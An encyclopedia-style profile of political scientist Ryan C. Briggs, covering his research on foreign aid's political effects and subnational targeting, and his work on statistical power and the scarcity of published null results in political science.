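# Ryan C. Briggs: Political Scientist at the University of Guelph

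## Education, academic posts and research on how aid affects politics

Ryan C. Briggs is a political scientist at the University of Guelph in Ontario, Canada, who studies foreign aid and African politics. Most of his research concerns official development assistance (ODA), which consists of government grants and cheap loans meant to promote development or welfare in poorer countries and excludes private charity and military aid. He has studied how aid affects elections and governments, and which parts of a country receive it, which are mostly the richer ones. He also writes about statistical power and the reliability of quantitative political science. Outside the university, he takes part in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. In May 2022 he posted "The AI Messiah", which likened the usual case for investing in AI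 alignment to a messianic prophecy.

### Career

Briggs earned his bachelor's degree at the University of Ottawa and his PhD at American University in Washington, DC. He chose American University to work with Deborah Bräutigam, whose research on aid he had read as an undergraduate. There he studied how aid affects politics in the countries that receive it, which was also the subject of the first article he published from American University, in 2012. In 2014 he became an assistant professor at Virginia Tech. The university's notice, *Ryan C. Briggs appointed assistant professor of political science*, lists his focus at the time as aid and electoral politics in sub-Saharan Africa.

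Briggs most likely moved to Guelph in 2018. Virginia Tech still listed him as a faculty member beside the Washington Post article *Development aid isn’t reaching the poorest. Here’s what that means* (2017), dated 13 December 2017. His paper *Receiving Foreign Aid Can Reduce Support for Incumbent Presidents* (2018), which went online on 18 September 2018, carries a Guelph address. He is now an associate professor in both the Department of Political Science and the Guelph Institute of Development Studies. He held the same post when he gave a talk in March 2026, announced in Western University's *It Must Be Very Hard to Publish Null Reports* (2026). The title refers to null results, which are results that are not statistically significant. Researchers call a result statistically significant when it would be unlikely (conventionally under 5%) if the true effect were zero. A null result does not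 by itself show that the effect is zero.

Briggs has also published research unrelated to aid. "Legal Families Without the Laws" (2016), written with Maya Berinzon, is about the fading of colonial law in French West Africa. Comparative lawyers sort legal systems into families, chiefly English common law and the civil law of continental Europe, and usually put a former colony in its coloniser's family. The title suggests that a country can remain in the French family after much of the French law has gone. The article won the Hessel Yntema Prize, which, according to his University of Guelph staff page, goes to the year's best article in the *American Journal of Comparative Law* by authors under 40. In 2019 Briggs published another paper on the region, about how far its formal institutions persist and why.

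### The comparison with oil

Briggs became interested in aid by thinking about oil, as he explained in an interview with the development scholar Dan Banik, In Pursuit of Development's *Making every dollar count*. A government that relies on taxes has to find out who its people are and what they own, so it builds registers, offices and a bureaucracy that reaches across the country, which are much the same things a working state needs. Taxpayers then want to know where their money went and press for a say in how the government uses it. Oil removes the need for all of this. The government only has to control a fairly small piece of land and sell what comes out of it, and money flows from the state to citizens instead of the other way. Aid looked similar to Briggs because it also lets a government provide services without taxing anyone, and very poor countries receive a great deal of it. If the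 analogy held, the political damage from aid might cancel out its benefits.

The oil half of the argument has obvious exceptions, including Canada, where Briggs was speaking from, and Norway, where his host was based. Both countries produce oil and have sound institutions. The usual answer is that oil does its damage when it arrives before representative government.

Aid could also do harm in other ways. Donors pay well by local standards and can hire the best people away from the civil service, and their reporting rules take up the time of the officials who remain. But donors, unlike buyers of oil, also care how a government behaves. In the early 1990s they withheld aid from Kenya and pushed the country towards multiparty elections. So theory alone does not clearly predict whether aid helps or harms, and Briggs has come to think the theory in this area is weak.

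The analogy requires citizens to care less about stolen aid than about stolen taxes, which experiments can test. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Foreign Aid, Oil Revenues, and Political Accountability*, ran seven experiments on politicians and the public in Ghana and Uganda. According to Jablonski's (2023) summary in *Voting for Foreign Aid*, telling citizens that a development project was funded by aid instead of taxes did not change their willingness to demand accountability. In a later lab-style experiment by the same group, people were more willing to punish leaders for misusing money that resembled taxes, but the difference disappeared once the researchers reminded them that the aid belonged to them too. Briggs cites the Ghana and Uganda work in support of his own view. That work is stronger evidence than a correlation between countries, but it tests only what citizens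 do and not the half of the argument about building a bureaucracy.

### Aid and elections

Briggs's own studies took up a narrower matter, whether aid helps the people already in office to stay there.

Aid to Ghana fell sharply and unexpectedly in 1999, and the governing National Democratic Congress (NDC) lost the election the next year. In *Electrifying the base?* (2012), Briggs examined whether the fall in aid had hurt the party. Ghana's finance ministry had kept no central record of where aid went within the country in those years, so he collected figures for one big scheme, the National Electrification Project, funded by the World Bank and other donors. A kilometre of high-voltage line costs the same whether it serves ten people or a thousand, so a region's area should predict its share of the money. Area did account for about half of the variation among Ghana's ten regions. Much of the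 rest looked political. Regions that leaned towards the NDC got more than their size would suggest, while Volta, an NDC stronghold, and Ashanti, a stronghold of its main rival, got less.

There were only ten regions, and those that favoured the NDC were also poor, so the pattern could have come from targeting need. Briggs therefore repeated the analysis with constituencies, the smallest units in national voting. Using the way the aid arrived as a quasi-experiment, he found that electrification raised the NDC's vote in the constituencies that received it. In *Electrifying the base?*, he calls the effect of pre-election swings in aid on voting "modest but measurable". The finding challenged a common defence of aid, that donors watch their money too closely for politicians to use it as patronage, because it came from an established democracy with strict donors.

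In his 2015 article in *International Interactions*, "The Influence of Aid Changes on African Election Outcomes", Briggs looked beyond a single country to study sudden changes in aid of perhaps 5 or 10 percentage points relative to earlier flows. Many of these changes start with the donor. For example, American voters may elect a more right-wing government that cuts the aid budget, and a recipient loses money through no fault of its own. Such changes are closer to random, which makes them more useful for working out cause and effect. Incumbents were more likely to win re-election when aid rose in the year before an election, but not when it changed a few years earlier or in the election year itself. Briggs considers this timing plausible because aid takes a while to produce things that voters can see. The timing also weakens some rival explanations. If donors generally favoured popular governments,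 the pattern should appear in other years too. However, testing several periods also raises the chance of finding a pattern by luck.

Briggs (2019) found the opposite effect in Nigeria, Senegal and Uganda, where receiving aid lowered the chance that a person intended to vote for the incumbent president by 8 to 10 percentage points. He matched the map coordinates of aid projects to several waves of opinion surveys, then compared people living near projects that had started just before a survey with people living near projects that would start just after it. Both groups live in places that attract aid, so the comparison removes much of what normally distinguishes such places from the rest of the country.

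He had expected the reverse, and told Banik that he "felt very uncomfortable about this paper". He proposed three explanations and could test two. He found little evidence that aid empowered citizens and so boosted the opposition. He found more evidence that aid disappointed people. Trust in the president and the ruling party fell near new projects, perhaps because the aid did not meet expectations, although people there reported no more corruption than others. He could not test the third explanation, that foreign money makes a government look unable to provide for its own people. He described his analysis of these explanations as exploratory because he thought of them after seeing the result. Later interviews by the political scientist Lindsay Dolan made the third explanation seem less likely, at least in Kenya, where, according to Briggs, people see getting aid as part of a politician's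 job.

His 2021 paper on Ghana, "Power to which people?", takes up the other half of the 2012 study by examining how electrification targets voters as parties alternate in office. It leaves open whether the people who get power lines credit the government for them. The paper is one of 17 articles listed in Exaly's *Ryan C Briggs* (2024), a bibliographic index.

### Why the election results disagree

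In a table of published estimates sorted by sign, Jablonski, Seim and Ahlback (2023) listed Briggs's 2012 and 2015 studies as "positive" and his three-country study as "negative". The studies they listed as mixed or null were by other researchers.

The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. In Ghana, Briggs used votes cast after power lines had arrived. In the three-country study, he used voting intentions surveyed soon after a project had begun, when it may have brought disruption and promises but few benefits. That would fit the finding about disappointed expectations, though nobody has shown that it explains the difference.

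Briggs has no general theory. He has suggested that some people vote for the ruling party because they depend on a local broker for school fees or help with a medical bill, and that they are free to vote as they like once their lives improve. He admits that this may overstate how much aid changes lives. Possibly, people who see a government project up close also dislike what they see. Banik suggested that a first benefit makes people demand more, and Briggs agreed that some related papers fit this explanation.

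Jablonski offers a more systematic explanation, in which voters treat an aid project as information about the incumbent. What they learn depends on how much control they think the government had over the project. That control ranges from none, when donors bypass the government through charities, to full, when they pay straight into its budget. A new school can win the president votes if people believe he fought for it, but it may lose him votes in the next village, where people wonder why he did not fight for them. Voters often misjudge the government's control. Citizens in Malawi, for example, regularly credit donors with government spending and the government with donors' spending. If Jablonski is right, researchers should expect a mixture of positive, negative and null results.

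The choice of measure is also a problem in the wider literature. Dreher, Pan and colleagues (2025) note that earlier researchers lacked good election data and mostly studied either survey answers or whether leaders stayed in office, which are often not the best guides to how people behave in an election. They cite Briggs's three-country study as an example of the first approach and his 2015 article as an example of the second. Their own study, which covers many places in several countries, found that aid can influence what citizens do at elections. The drop of 8 to 10 points was in stated intentions in three countries, and it may not carry over to actual votes.

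Briggs told Banik that he had grown steadily more sceptical that anyone can detect such effects by running regressions on this kind of data, even when the researcher does everything right. He has not given up on statistical work, but his doubt extends to his own papers, including the 2015 study with its neat timing.

### Does aid harm institutions?

Helping an incumbent win is not the same as damaging a country's institutions. *The effects of aid on political outcomes*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes in discussing the election studies that aid might equally prop up a bad government or save a good one, so the net result is what matters. In his own post on the forum, Briggs argued more broadly that there is little good evidence that aid systematically harms political institutions. He was disagreeing with the economist Angus Deaton and with Larry Temkin and Martha Nussbaum,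 philosophers who have relied on Deaton.

Much of the early evidence of harm came from comparing countries at one moment. Those that got more aid tended to have worse governments. But donors send aid to badly governed places, so the correlation is weak evidence that aid makes governments worse. Briggs puts more trust in panel data, which follow the same countries over years as their aid rises and falls, and he relied on two papers of that kind.

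The first, Sarah Blodgett Bermeo's *Aid Is Not Oil* (2016), uses data from 1973 to 2010. During the Cold War, aid did make autocracies less likely to democratise. Afterwards the effect mostly vanished, as donors lost interest in supporting useful dictators and began to care more about democracy. Countries of great strategic value may be an exception, though Briggs doubts that the data can reliably show this.

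Jones and Tarp (2015), in *Does foreign aid harm political institutions?*, covered 104 countries from 1983 to 2010. They averaged five measures of institutions: democracy, the number of players who can veto a decision, limits on the executive, political terror and the independence of judges. They scaled the average so that 100 points equal one standard deviation. In four comparisons between countries, one unit of aid relative to GDP (presumably one percentage point) was associated with institutions 3.3 to 6.9 points better. When they followed countries over four-year periods, the gains were smaller, between 1.3 and 2.2 points. Most of the benefit came from steady flows of aid meant for governance. Unlike aid, oil and gas exports were associated with worse institutions in these data, with exporters scoring 62 to 79 points below other countries in the same four comparisons.

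Jones and Tarp tried to rule out the possibility that better institutions attract more aid, but the outside variables they used were weak by their own tests. When they compared the change in a country's aid between the first and last six years with the change in its institutions, the estimate shrank to 0.8 points, with a standard error of 0.9, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The result is still informative because the 95% confidence interval extends down only to about minus 1 point, so serious harm is unlikely if the model is right. Briggs believes these papers only a little, and he asks readers to be equally sceptical of Deaton, whose claim he thinks rests on no systematic analysis.

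One commenter on the post worried that researchers measure democracy badly, which makes it hard to find any effect, including a harmful one. Briggs, who posts as ryancbriggs, replied that ordinary measurement error in the outcome adds noise but does not bias the estimate. He added that Jones and Tarp had found small positive effects, so his argument did not depend on an imprecise null result, although he was unsure that those effects were real.

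Another commenter brought up Afghanistan, where aid had paid for around three-quarters of the government's budget. The commenter argued that the government was so inefficient that it drove people towards the Taliban. Briggs said he was no expert on the country and would not be surprised if aid had affected politics in particular places at particular times. He thought aid to Afghanistan had probably not worked well. He was open to the idea that the country would have been better off without it, but guessed that its main problems were larger than aid and that aid had only a slight effect in any direction. A reader who had lived there objected to the judgment that aid had probably not worked well, since it had covered everything from feeding children to funding unaccountable police, and child malnutrition rose steeply after most of the projects collapsed.

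Readers also asked whether this applied to private charity. Ian Turner asked if the programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends would mostly fall outside ODA. Briggs said yes, and added that researchers in the field generally worry less about such charities. That puzzled one reader, because official aid passes through a government that has to account for it, while private money need not. Briggs tentatively answered that size mattered most, because a flow probably has to be large before it can distort a government, and charity is usually small relative to a national budget. He did not claim that a large flow alone would cause trouble.

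In the same exchange he drew attention to the wording of his title. He stood by the claim that good evidence of harm is lacking, but said that good evidence of harmlessness is lacking too. He went further than the title in his personal guess that aid sometimes has medium-sized political effects in particular countries, good or bad, but that its average effects in recent decades have been very small.

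## Where aid projects go within countries

Briggs has also studied whether aid reaches poor people, which depends heavily on where donors put their projects. Clinics, schools, wells and most roads mainly help the people who live near them, so donors who want to reduce poverty with such projects have to build them near the poor.

Briggs studies subnational targeting, the choice of where inside a country aid projects go. Economists usually use "targeting" to mean choosing which individuals or households should get a benefit, often by estimating a family's poverty from things that are easy to observe. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, asked whether the most deprived households also gain the most from help. Briggs argued on *In Pursuit of Development* that geography matters even for benefits open to everyone, because people usually have to go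 somewhere to get them. For example, all adults may have the right to vote, but politicians decide where the polling stations go and how many staff work there, and in some places people wait for hours.

### Allowing for population

Richer areas often have more people, so a large amount of aid there does not necessarily show favouritism. Suppose a country has a city region of 4 million people, a quarter of them poor, and a rural region of 1 million people, four-fifths of them poor. Donors spend $88 million in the city region and $12 million in the rural one. That is $22 per person in the city region and $12 in the rural region, so the aid favours the richer region conditional on population, meaning after allowing for how many people live in each place. Without that adjustment, aid would seem to follow the poor, because the city region has more poor people (1 million against 800,000) and gets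 more money. Regressions make the same kind of adjustment across hundreds or thousands of places.

*How Effective Is the World Bank at Targeting Sub-National Poverty in Africa?*, an early Brookings analysis of 24 countries, found that in Kenya, for example, the World Bank did well at reaching regions with many poor people but avoided those with the highest poverty rates. On an index that combined both criteria, the Bank favoured poorer regions in only 5 of the 24 countries.

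### Rich and poor regions in 17 African countries

For *Does Foreign Aid Target the Poorest?* (2017), Briggs used about 1,400 locations of aid projects that the World Bank and the African Development Bank approved in 2009 and 2010. He matched them to household surveys from 17 countries with 195 regions in total. The surveys rank households by their possessions and housing and divide the population into five equal groups, or wealth quintiles. Briggs calculated the share of each quintile living in each region, which captures the mix of richer and poorer people that a regional average would hide. Nairobi, for instance, held 36% of Kenya's richest fifth and almost nobody from the other four. North Eastern province held 10% of the poorest fifth and 0.5% of the richest.

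He then compared these fractions with each region's share of the country's aid, controlling for its area, recent battles and whether it contained the capital. A region with 10 percentage points more of the country's richest fifth got about 6 points more of the aid money. If aid followed population, the figure would be 2 points, because 10% of a fifth of the population is 2% of the population. The estimate for the poorest fifth was about 3 points and not statistically significant. Across 93 versions of the test, the richest fifth had a significant effect in 92 and the poorest in 3.

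The estimate for the poorest was still above the 2-point benchmark, but it may include aid drawn by the middle groups, who tend to live in the same regions and whom Briggs left out of that regression. The contrast is sharper in his preferred version, which uses logarithms. A 10% larger share of the richest goes with roughly 7% more aid, while a 10% larger share of the poorest goes with roughly 1% more. The study is good evidence that donors favour regions where the richest live, but weaker evidence about how badly the poorest do.

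Briggs chose a case in which donors should find it easy to reach the poor. These banks are under less pressure than individual governments to reward allies, and projects are easier to direct than money paid into a recipient's budget. He also used planned spending, which excludes any later theft or diversion. He concluded that donors have little control over where aid goes, which would make aid more like oil revenue than its defenders suppose. The pattern alone does not establish this because, as he acknowledged, donors might not care where projects go or might not know where the poor live.

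### From regions to a grid

Regions are large, and a project in a poor region may be in its richest town. Briggs (2018), in *Poor targeting*, therefore divided Africa into about 10,500 cells of roughly 50 by 50 km. He measured whether each cell got any aid, how many projects it got and how much money they were worth. He measured poverty by light at night, travel time to a major city, distance from the capital, child malnutrition and infant mortality. Aid still went to the richer cells after he allowed for population and compared cells only within the same country. According to Quartz's *Development aid in Africa is flowing to the rich in urban areas*, cells got more aid if they had more light, had less child malnutrition and were closer to cities and the capital. Two of the five poverty measures are about remoteness, and poor places are often remote, so Briggs could not separate poverty from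 remoteness in this study.

In *Why Does Aid Not Target the Poorest?* (2021), Briggs extended the grid to every country that received World Bank aid, using projects from 1995 to 2005 and measuring wealth by light at night. About 2% of cells got a new project in a given year. If two cells had the same population but one had about 2.7 times as much light, the brighter cell had about 1.5 times the odds of getting a project. If both got one, the brighter cell received about 26% more money. Closeness to the capital did not explain the difference, and there was no obvious trend over time. The tendency for aid to go to richer places was strongest in sub-Saharan Africa and weaker in South Asia and Latin America.

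### Asking the people who run the projects

Maps of finished projects omit projects that were never started, so they are a poor guide to why donors pass over some places. For the second half of the 2021 paper, Briggs ran a conjoint experiment with World Bank task team leaders, the staff who supervise projects and deal with the borrowing government. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features the researcher varies at random, which shows how those features affect their choices. Briggs preregistered the experiment, filing his analysis code before he collected any data.

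In May 2019 Briggs emailed 2,478 people, and 115 completed the survey. Each saw five pairs of imaginary projects, which gave 1,150 observations. The projects differed in budget, in the income, remoteness and politics of the area, and in whether the government or a charity would do the work. Because Briggs assigned income and remoteness separately, he could tell their effects apart. For every pair, respondents answered five questions, one for each possible explanation of the tilt.

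| Possible explanation | What the task team leaders thought |
|---|---|
| Recipient governments prefer projects in richer areas | Governments modestly prefer poorer areas |
| Projects in richer areas win World Bank approval more easily | Approval is easier in poorer areas |
| Projects in poorer areas are harder to carry out | They are, and so are projects in rural and remote areas |
| Projects in poorer areas get worse ratings afterwards | Ratings are higher in poorer areas |
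| Aid does more for development in richer areas | It does more in poorer and more remote areas |

The results supported only one explanation, difficulty of implementation. Briggs presents nearly all the estimates as graphs, but he describes one in the text. When a project was in the president's hometown, staff picked it more than 70% of the time as the one the government would prefer, a larger effect than any related to poverty.

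The answers about development surprised him. He had been saying for a year or two that aid probably goes to richer areas because it works better there, since a school needs roads, electricity and security around it. He had told Quartz in 2017 that donors faced a trade-off between "doing the most good per dollar and leaving no one behind", but the staff did not see one. Briggs has since suggested that the same investment may achieve more where there has been little before. In the paper, he thought it more likely that staff see relieving poverty as the main purpose of aid, in which case their answers would be weak evidence of how well projects work.

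### From difficulty to avoidance

Briggs infers that staff avoid places where the work is hard, but none of the five questions was about which project the respondent would take on. The respondents rated getting new projects approved as very important to their careers, and they thought approval was easier in poor areas. For the inference to hold, the difficulty of working in those areas has to outweigh that advantage.

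It may well do so. Task team leaders usually supervise at least four or five projects at once, and one told Briggs that preparation budgets shrank every year. The same person had been due to visit a school two and a half days' travel away but didn't go. Others wrote to Briggs about security rules that kept them close to cities. An exploratory comparison is also consistent with this. The 46 respondents who had worked mostly in Africa, where the tilt is strongest, saw remote projects as especially hard to carry out. They also expected such projects to get worse ratings, which the other 69 did not.

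Only about 5% of the people Briggs emailed replied. He weighted their answers to match the World Bank's mix of regions and sectors, but he could not correct for differences in outlook between those who replied and those who did not. Because the Bank's mission is to end poverty, its staff may also feel obliged to say that aid works best among the poor, though Briggs's invitation mentioned only career incentives and project selection. Their answers about what governments want are also second-hand.

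Custer (2022), in *As budgets shrink, study finds little evidence aid is directed to the worst-off*, describes later research by Ariel BenYishay, Matthew DiLorenzo and Carrie Dolan on $630 billion of World Bank commitments at more than 60,000 locations. They too found that projects went to wealthier, more urban districts, but they found no evidence that differences in the cost of delivering aid were large enough to explain the pattern. This counts against a simple explanation based on expense, but less so against Briggs's version, because a trip can cost little relative to a project's budget and still deter a busy supervisor.

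### How far the pattern holds

The main challenge to the worldwide finding is *Putting your money where your mouth is*, by Öhler, Negre and colleagues (2019). They used income or consumption surveys to find where the poorest 40% of people lived in 58 countries, and compared this with World Bank funding from 2005 to 2014. In 41 of the countries, regions with more of these people got more money. Once the researchers allowed for population, the average relationship turned negative, as in the invented example above, but this was entirely due to sub-Saharan Africa. In Latin America poorer regions got more, and elsewhere there was no clear relationship.

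Öhler and colleagues also criticised the use of light at night, citing research in Sri Lanka where it explained only 10% of the variation in poverty rates. Briggs's worldwide result depends on light, but his African result does not, since he had already found it using household surveys and child malnutrition. The two studies could both be right if donors treat provinces fairly but choose the richer places inside them, which only grid-level data would show. The tilt toward richer places is so far well supported in Africa and less certain elsewhere.

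The location data also have gaps. For the 2021 study, Briggs kept only projects whose location was known to within 25 km, which excluded about half the data. This could matter if remote projects tend to have vaguer records. When he added projects whose location was known only to the district, he had 73% of the records and the tilt remained. The rest went unexamined, including some aid that has no single location, such as training for officials. The records also give only a project's total cost, so he divided it equally among its sites. This could distort the dollar results, but not the finding about which cells got a project. *Temporal Dynamics of Development Aid in Africa*, a 2026 paper that uses the same World Bank data, similarly warns against reading its "local" estimates as exact.

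Briggs relies on World Bank data because few other donors publish good location data over many years and countries. *Leaving No One Behind?* (2018) is his most direct check on whether the pattern holds for other donors. It covers nearly all donors in Nigeria, Senegal and Uganda, and finds that richer survey respondents lived closer to projects that started soon after the survey. His broader study, *Results from single-donor analyses of project aid success seem to generalize* (2020), compares seven donors and finds that similar features of countries and projects are associated with success for most of them. That makes it more reasonable to learn about aid from one donor. But the study measured success by project ratings, and donors with similar patterns in their ratings could still choose quite different places for their projects.

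Aid to a rich area does not necessarily benefit rich people. A power station can help poor people far away, and a project in a wealthy region may serve only its poorest residents. Öhler and colleagues found a tilt against poorer regions in transport, energy and mining, but not in health and education, where being nearby matters most. This reduces the concern that aid misses poor people but does not remove it, since health and education projects did not favour poorer regions either. In the research that Custer describes, health aid became more likely to go to the districts with the lowest child mortality once countries passed the World Bank's lower-middle-income line.

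The most recent work mostly takes the pattern as given. Daoud, Conlin and Jerzak (2025), in *Chinese vs. World Bank Development Projects*, cite Briggs for it and control for local wealth rather than testing it again. They studied 9,899 neighbourhoods in 36 African countries between 2002 and 2013. Using satellite images alone, they could usually predict better than chance which neighbourhoods would get projects, and World Bank sites were often easier to predict than Chinese ones. This fits the idea that roads and other visible features guide placement, but it does not show that staff avoid difficult places. They also estimate that projects from both donors raised local wealth on average. If so, putting projects in richer places would tend to widen the gaps within countries. The World Bank location records used in all this research stop in 2014, so it cannot show whether aid still favours richer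 places.

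## Research on the reliability of political science

Alongside his work on aid, Briggs studies how political scientists produce and publish their findings. His papers on the subject cover who gets published, how often studies are too small to detect the effects they test for, and what happens to null results.

### Who publishes on African politics

In *Gender and location in African politics scholarship: The other white man's burden?*, Briggs and Weathers (2016) examined articles published in *African Affairs* and *The Journal of Modern African Studies* from 1993 to 2013. They reported in an Oxford University Press interview with the same main title that women's share of articles stayed at around 20% until 2003 and then rose to around 50% over the next decade, while the share by authors based in Africa fell from nearly 30% to about 15%. Other scholars also cited Africa-based authors less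 than authors based elsewhere, but did not cite women less than men.

Briggs and Weathers pointed to low and falling acceptance rates for scholars in Africa as the explanation, and found evidence against a drop in submissions. Acceptance rates could have fallen because editors had become less fair or because submissions had become weaker. Editors told Briggs and Weathers informally that quality was the main barrier. Briggs and Weathers thought any decline in quality might be due to a broad shift of funding from universities to primary schools, but they had no good way to measure the quality of unpublished articles.

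The citation gap remained after they allowed for single-country case studies and the use of statistics. In titles, the word that most distinguished authors outside Africa was "Africa", while for authors on the continent the words were "Nigeria", "Botswana" and "South Africa". Authors outside Africa also wrote more about conflict and economics. An article on South Africa's internal politics may attract fewer citations than one on conflict across the continent, though the researchers could not link the difference in topics to the gap.

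### Statistical power

Statistical power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. It depends on how large the true effect is relative to the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Call this ratio h. A two-sided test at the 5% level treats an estimate as significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction, so

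power = Φ(h − 1.96) + Φ(−h − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the true effect is positive, the first term is the chance of a significant result with the right sign and the second is the chance of one with the wrong sign.

Suppose a campaign raises turnout by 0.65 percentage points and a study of it has a standard error of 1 point. Then h, the true effect divided by the standard error, is 0.65, and power is about 10%. About nine in ten such studies would miss the effect. The rest would overstate its size, because an estimate must be at least 1.96 points in either direction to be significant, and 1.96 is three times the true effect. About 5% of the significant results would even have the wrong sign. The usual target of 80% power requires an h of about 2.8. Reaching it would take about 19 times as many people, because the standard error shrinks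 only with the square root of the sample size.

### How much power political scientists have

In *Quantitative Political Science Research Is Greatly Underpowered*, Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues (2026) collected over 16,000 tests from about 2,000 articles in 46 areas of political science. Median statistical power was about 10%, and only about one test in ten had at least 80%.

Nobody knows the true effects, so the researchers used averages from meta-analyses, which pool many estimates of the same relationship. *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered*, an earlier discussion paper (Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues, 2022), describes the method. The researchers searched 141 journals, found 82 suitable meta-analytic articles and obtained the data for 46, which contained 351 meta-analyses and 16,649 tests. For each test, they calculated how likely a study with the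 same standard error was to detect the average effect in the test's meta-analysis.

These averages are probably too large, because significant results are easier to publish and are often exaggerated. In the data, test statistics clustered at and just above the usual thresholds for significance. Inflated averages make power look higher than it is, so the 10% figure is probably too high. The main estimate also uses a weighted average that gives precise studies more influence, and the two other corrections tested gave even lower power.

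Even when Arel-Bundock and colleagues multiplied every average effect by five, a third of the tests fell short of 50% power. This addresses the possible objection that researchers plan their studies to detect effects larger than the average in the literature. The data also show the exaggeration expected from the turnout example. Of the 7,775 significant results, 15% had the opposite sign to the average for their meta-analysis. Among the others, the median estimate was 3.0 times the average.

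The team also surveyed people who had published in the methods journal *Political Analysis* between 2010 and 2021, and 131 of them (27%) replied. On average, they guessed that 66% of tests had at least 50% power and 43% had at least 80%. In the data, the shares were about a fifth and a tenth. The tests came from meta-analyses, which few studies enter, so they may not be typical of the discipline. Three-quarters of the respondents thought that tests in meta-analyses had at least as much power as other tests, but this is limited reassurance because the respondents had greatly overestimated power on average.

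The most serious criticism, made by Faridani (2026) in *Testing for Underpowered Literatures*, is that methods of this kind assume every study in a group estimates the same true effect, which may be false and is almost impossible to check. If effects vary, using their average can understate power. For example, suppose half the studies in a group have an h of 0 and half have an h of 1.3. The average of 0.65 implies 10% power, but the actual chances of a significant result are 5% and 26%, or about 15% overall. The 10% figure is therefore less certain than the number of tests suggests, although effects would have to vary a great deal to bring typical power near 80%.

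Power also differs greatly between topics. Most of the 351 meta-analyses had median power below 10%, but a substantial share were above 80%. Larger samples may not be the best remedy for every kind of study. Faridani estimated that doubling the sample of every randomised trial in leading economics journals would raise average power by only 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for other kinds of study. He suggests that funders of trials consider paying for better measurement instead.

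### The missing null results

If most tests have little power, most should give null results, but political science journals are full of significant ones. To measure the imbalance, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, had a large language model read 101,475 articles published in 156 journals from 2010 to 2024. The model recorded each article's methods and whether its abstract reported significant results, null results or both. The researchers used abstracts because authors put the findings they consider most important there, while tables may also include null results that authors hoped for, such as finding no effect on a group that a policy should not have affected.

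Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% reported a significant result in the abstract, 18% reported a null result, and 1.7% reported only null results. Only 0.42% of abstracts included a claim to rule out an effect large enough to matter.

To validate the coding, the team drew a sample with one article per journal for each five-year period. Two trained graduate students and OpenAI's GPT-5 coded every article in it. The team accepted answers on which all three agreed, and one of the professors settled disagreements without knowing who had given which answer. The team then tested a cheaper model, GPT-5 mini, against these answers. It was about 17 percentage points better than the students at detecting features that were present (95% interval 2 to 35) and cost roughly a thousandth as much, so the team used it for the full set. That comparison pools everything the model had to code,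 not only null results, and a mistake shared by all three original coders would have counted as correct. Still, errors would have to be very large to explain a split of 94% to 1.7%.

Briggs and colleagues then calculated how many results should be null. They took average power to be 25%, based on the earlier study, where a minority of powerful tests pull the mean well above the median. They also assumed, generously, that three-quarters of the hypotheses political scientists test are true. On these assumptions, 20% of tests should be significant (0.75 × 0.25 from true hypotheses, plus 0.25 × 0.05 from false ones by chance) and 80% should be null. If a study has five independent main tests, the chance that all five are null is about a third (0.8⁵).

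So about a third of studies should have only null results to report, but fewer than 2% of abstracts report only null results. The gap implies that significant results are much more likely to be published than null ones. To match the data, a study with five null results can have only about a 4% chance of being published with any of them in its abstract. Across a range of assumptions, the authors estimate that significant results are 10 to 100 times as likely as null ones to be published. The conclusion does not depend on power being as low as 25%. Even if power were 50% and half of all hypotheses were true, about 70% of tests should be null.

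The estimate describes the results that authors highlight, and null results are much more common in the body of articles. In the data for the power study, 53% of tests were not significant. Some of the selection therefore probably happens when authors decide what to put in the abstract. This is less harmful than leaving a study unpublished, but many readers see only the abstract.

Briggs and colleagues cannot say who is responsible for the scarcity of null results. Researchers may drop projects that find nothing, or try different analyses until something becomes significant. Editors and reviewers may reject null results, or authors may not submit them because they expect rejection. Earlier research cited in the paper suggests that authors are mainly responsible. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits followed survey experiments run through a single programme and found that researchers often did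 not write up null results. Brodeur and colleagues obtained confidential records of journal submissions and found signs of selective analysis in manuscripts before peer review, and that peer review changed this little.

### Whether practice has improved

Political scientists have adopted several reforms since 2010. At the top three journals, nearly all statistical articles now come with replication files, and almost a third are preregistered. Null results are more common in preregistered articles, where 39% of abstracts report at least one and 6.3% report only null results. Researchers who choose to preregister may be unusually willing to report null results, so this does not show that requiring preregistration would help. Across all statistical articles, the share with only null results was 1.8% in 2010–2014 and 1.7% in 2020–2024.

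Torreblanca, Dinneen and colleagues (2026), in *The Credibility Revolution in Political Science*, also used language models, here to classify 91,632 articles from 2003 to 2023. They looked at how quantitative explanatory studies supported their claims about cause and effect. The share relying on experiments, natural experiments and similar designs rose from 15% to 40%. Survey experiments, which usually test how a piece of information changes people's answers, made up 44% of these studies in 2023. Only 16% of experimental papers reported a power analysis, and 6% had a pre-analysis plan. Torreblanca and colleagues call the change a "partial reform" and do not claim that published findings have become more likely to be correct.

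The two studies are compatible. Better designs help researchers separate cause from correlation, but a small randomised experiment can still have very little power, and researchers can still leave a null result unpublished. A more direct remedy is the registered report, in which a journal accepts a study before anyone knows the results. Briggs and colleagues cite a comparison in psychology where 96% of ordinary articles had significant results but only 44% of registered reports did.

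### The StrongMinds recommendation

In 2023 Briggs applied the same concerns to a charity recommendation. The Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on people's wellbeing, recommended StrongMinds, which provides group therapy for depression in Uganda and Zambia. McGuire (2023), of the institute, defended the choice in *Evaluating StrongMinds* on the Effective Altruism Forum, citing his 2021 meta-analysis of 39 trials of psychotherapy in poorer countries. Briggs could not find two standard graphs in the meta-analysis: a forest plot, which shows each study's estimate, and a funnel plot. He asked for them and offered to make them himself if the data were available.

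A funnel plot shows each study as a dot, with its estimated effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, so that the most precise studies are at the top. The results of small studies vary more, so the dots should form a roughly symmetrical upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are not published, one of the lower corners will be empty and the average effect will be too high. A funnel can also be lopsided for other reasons, for instance if the small trials offered more intensive therapy.

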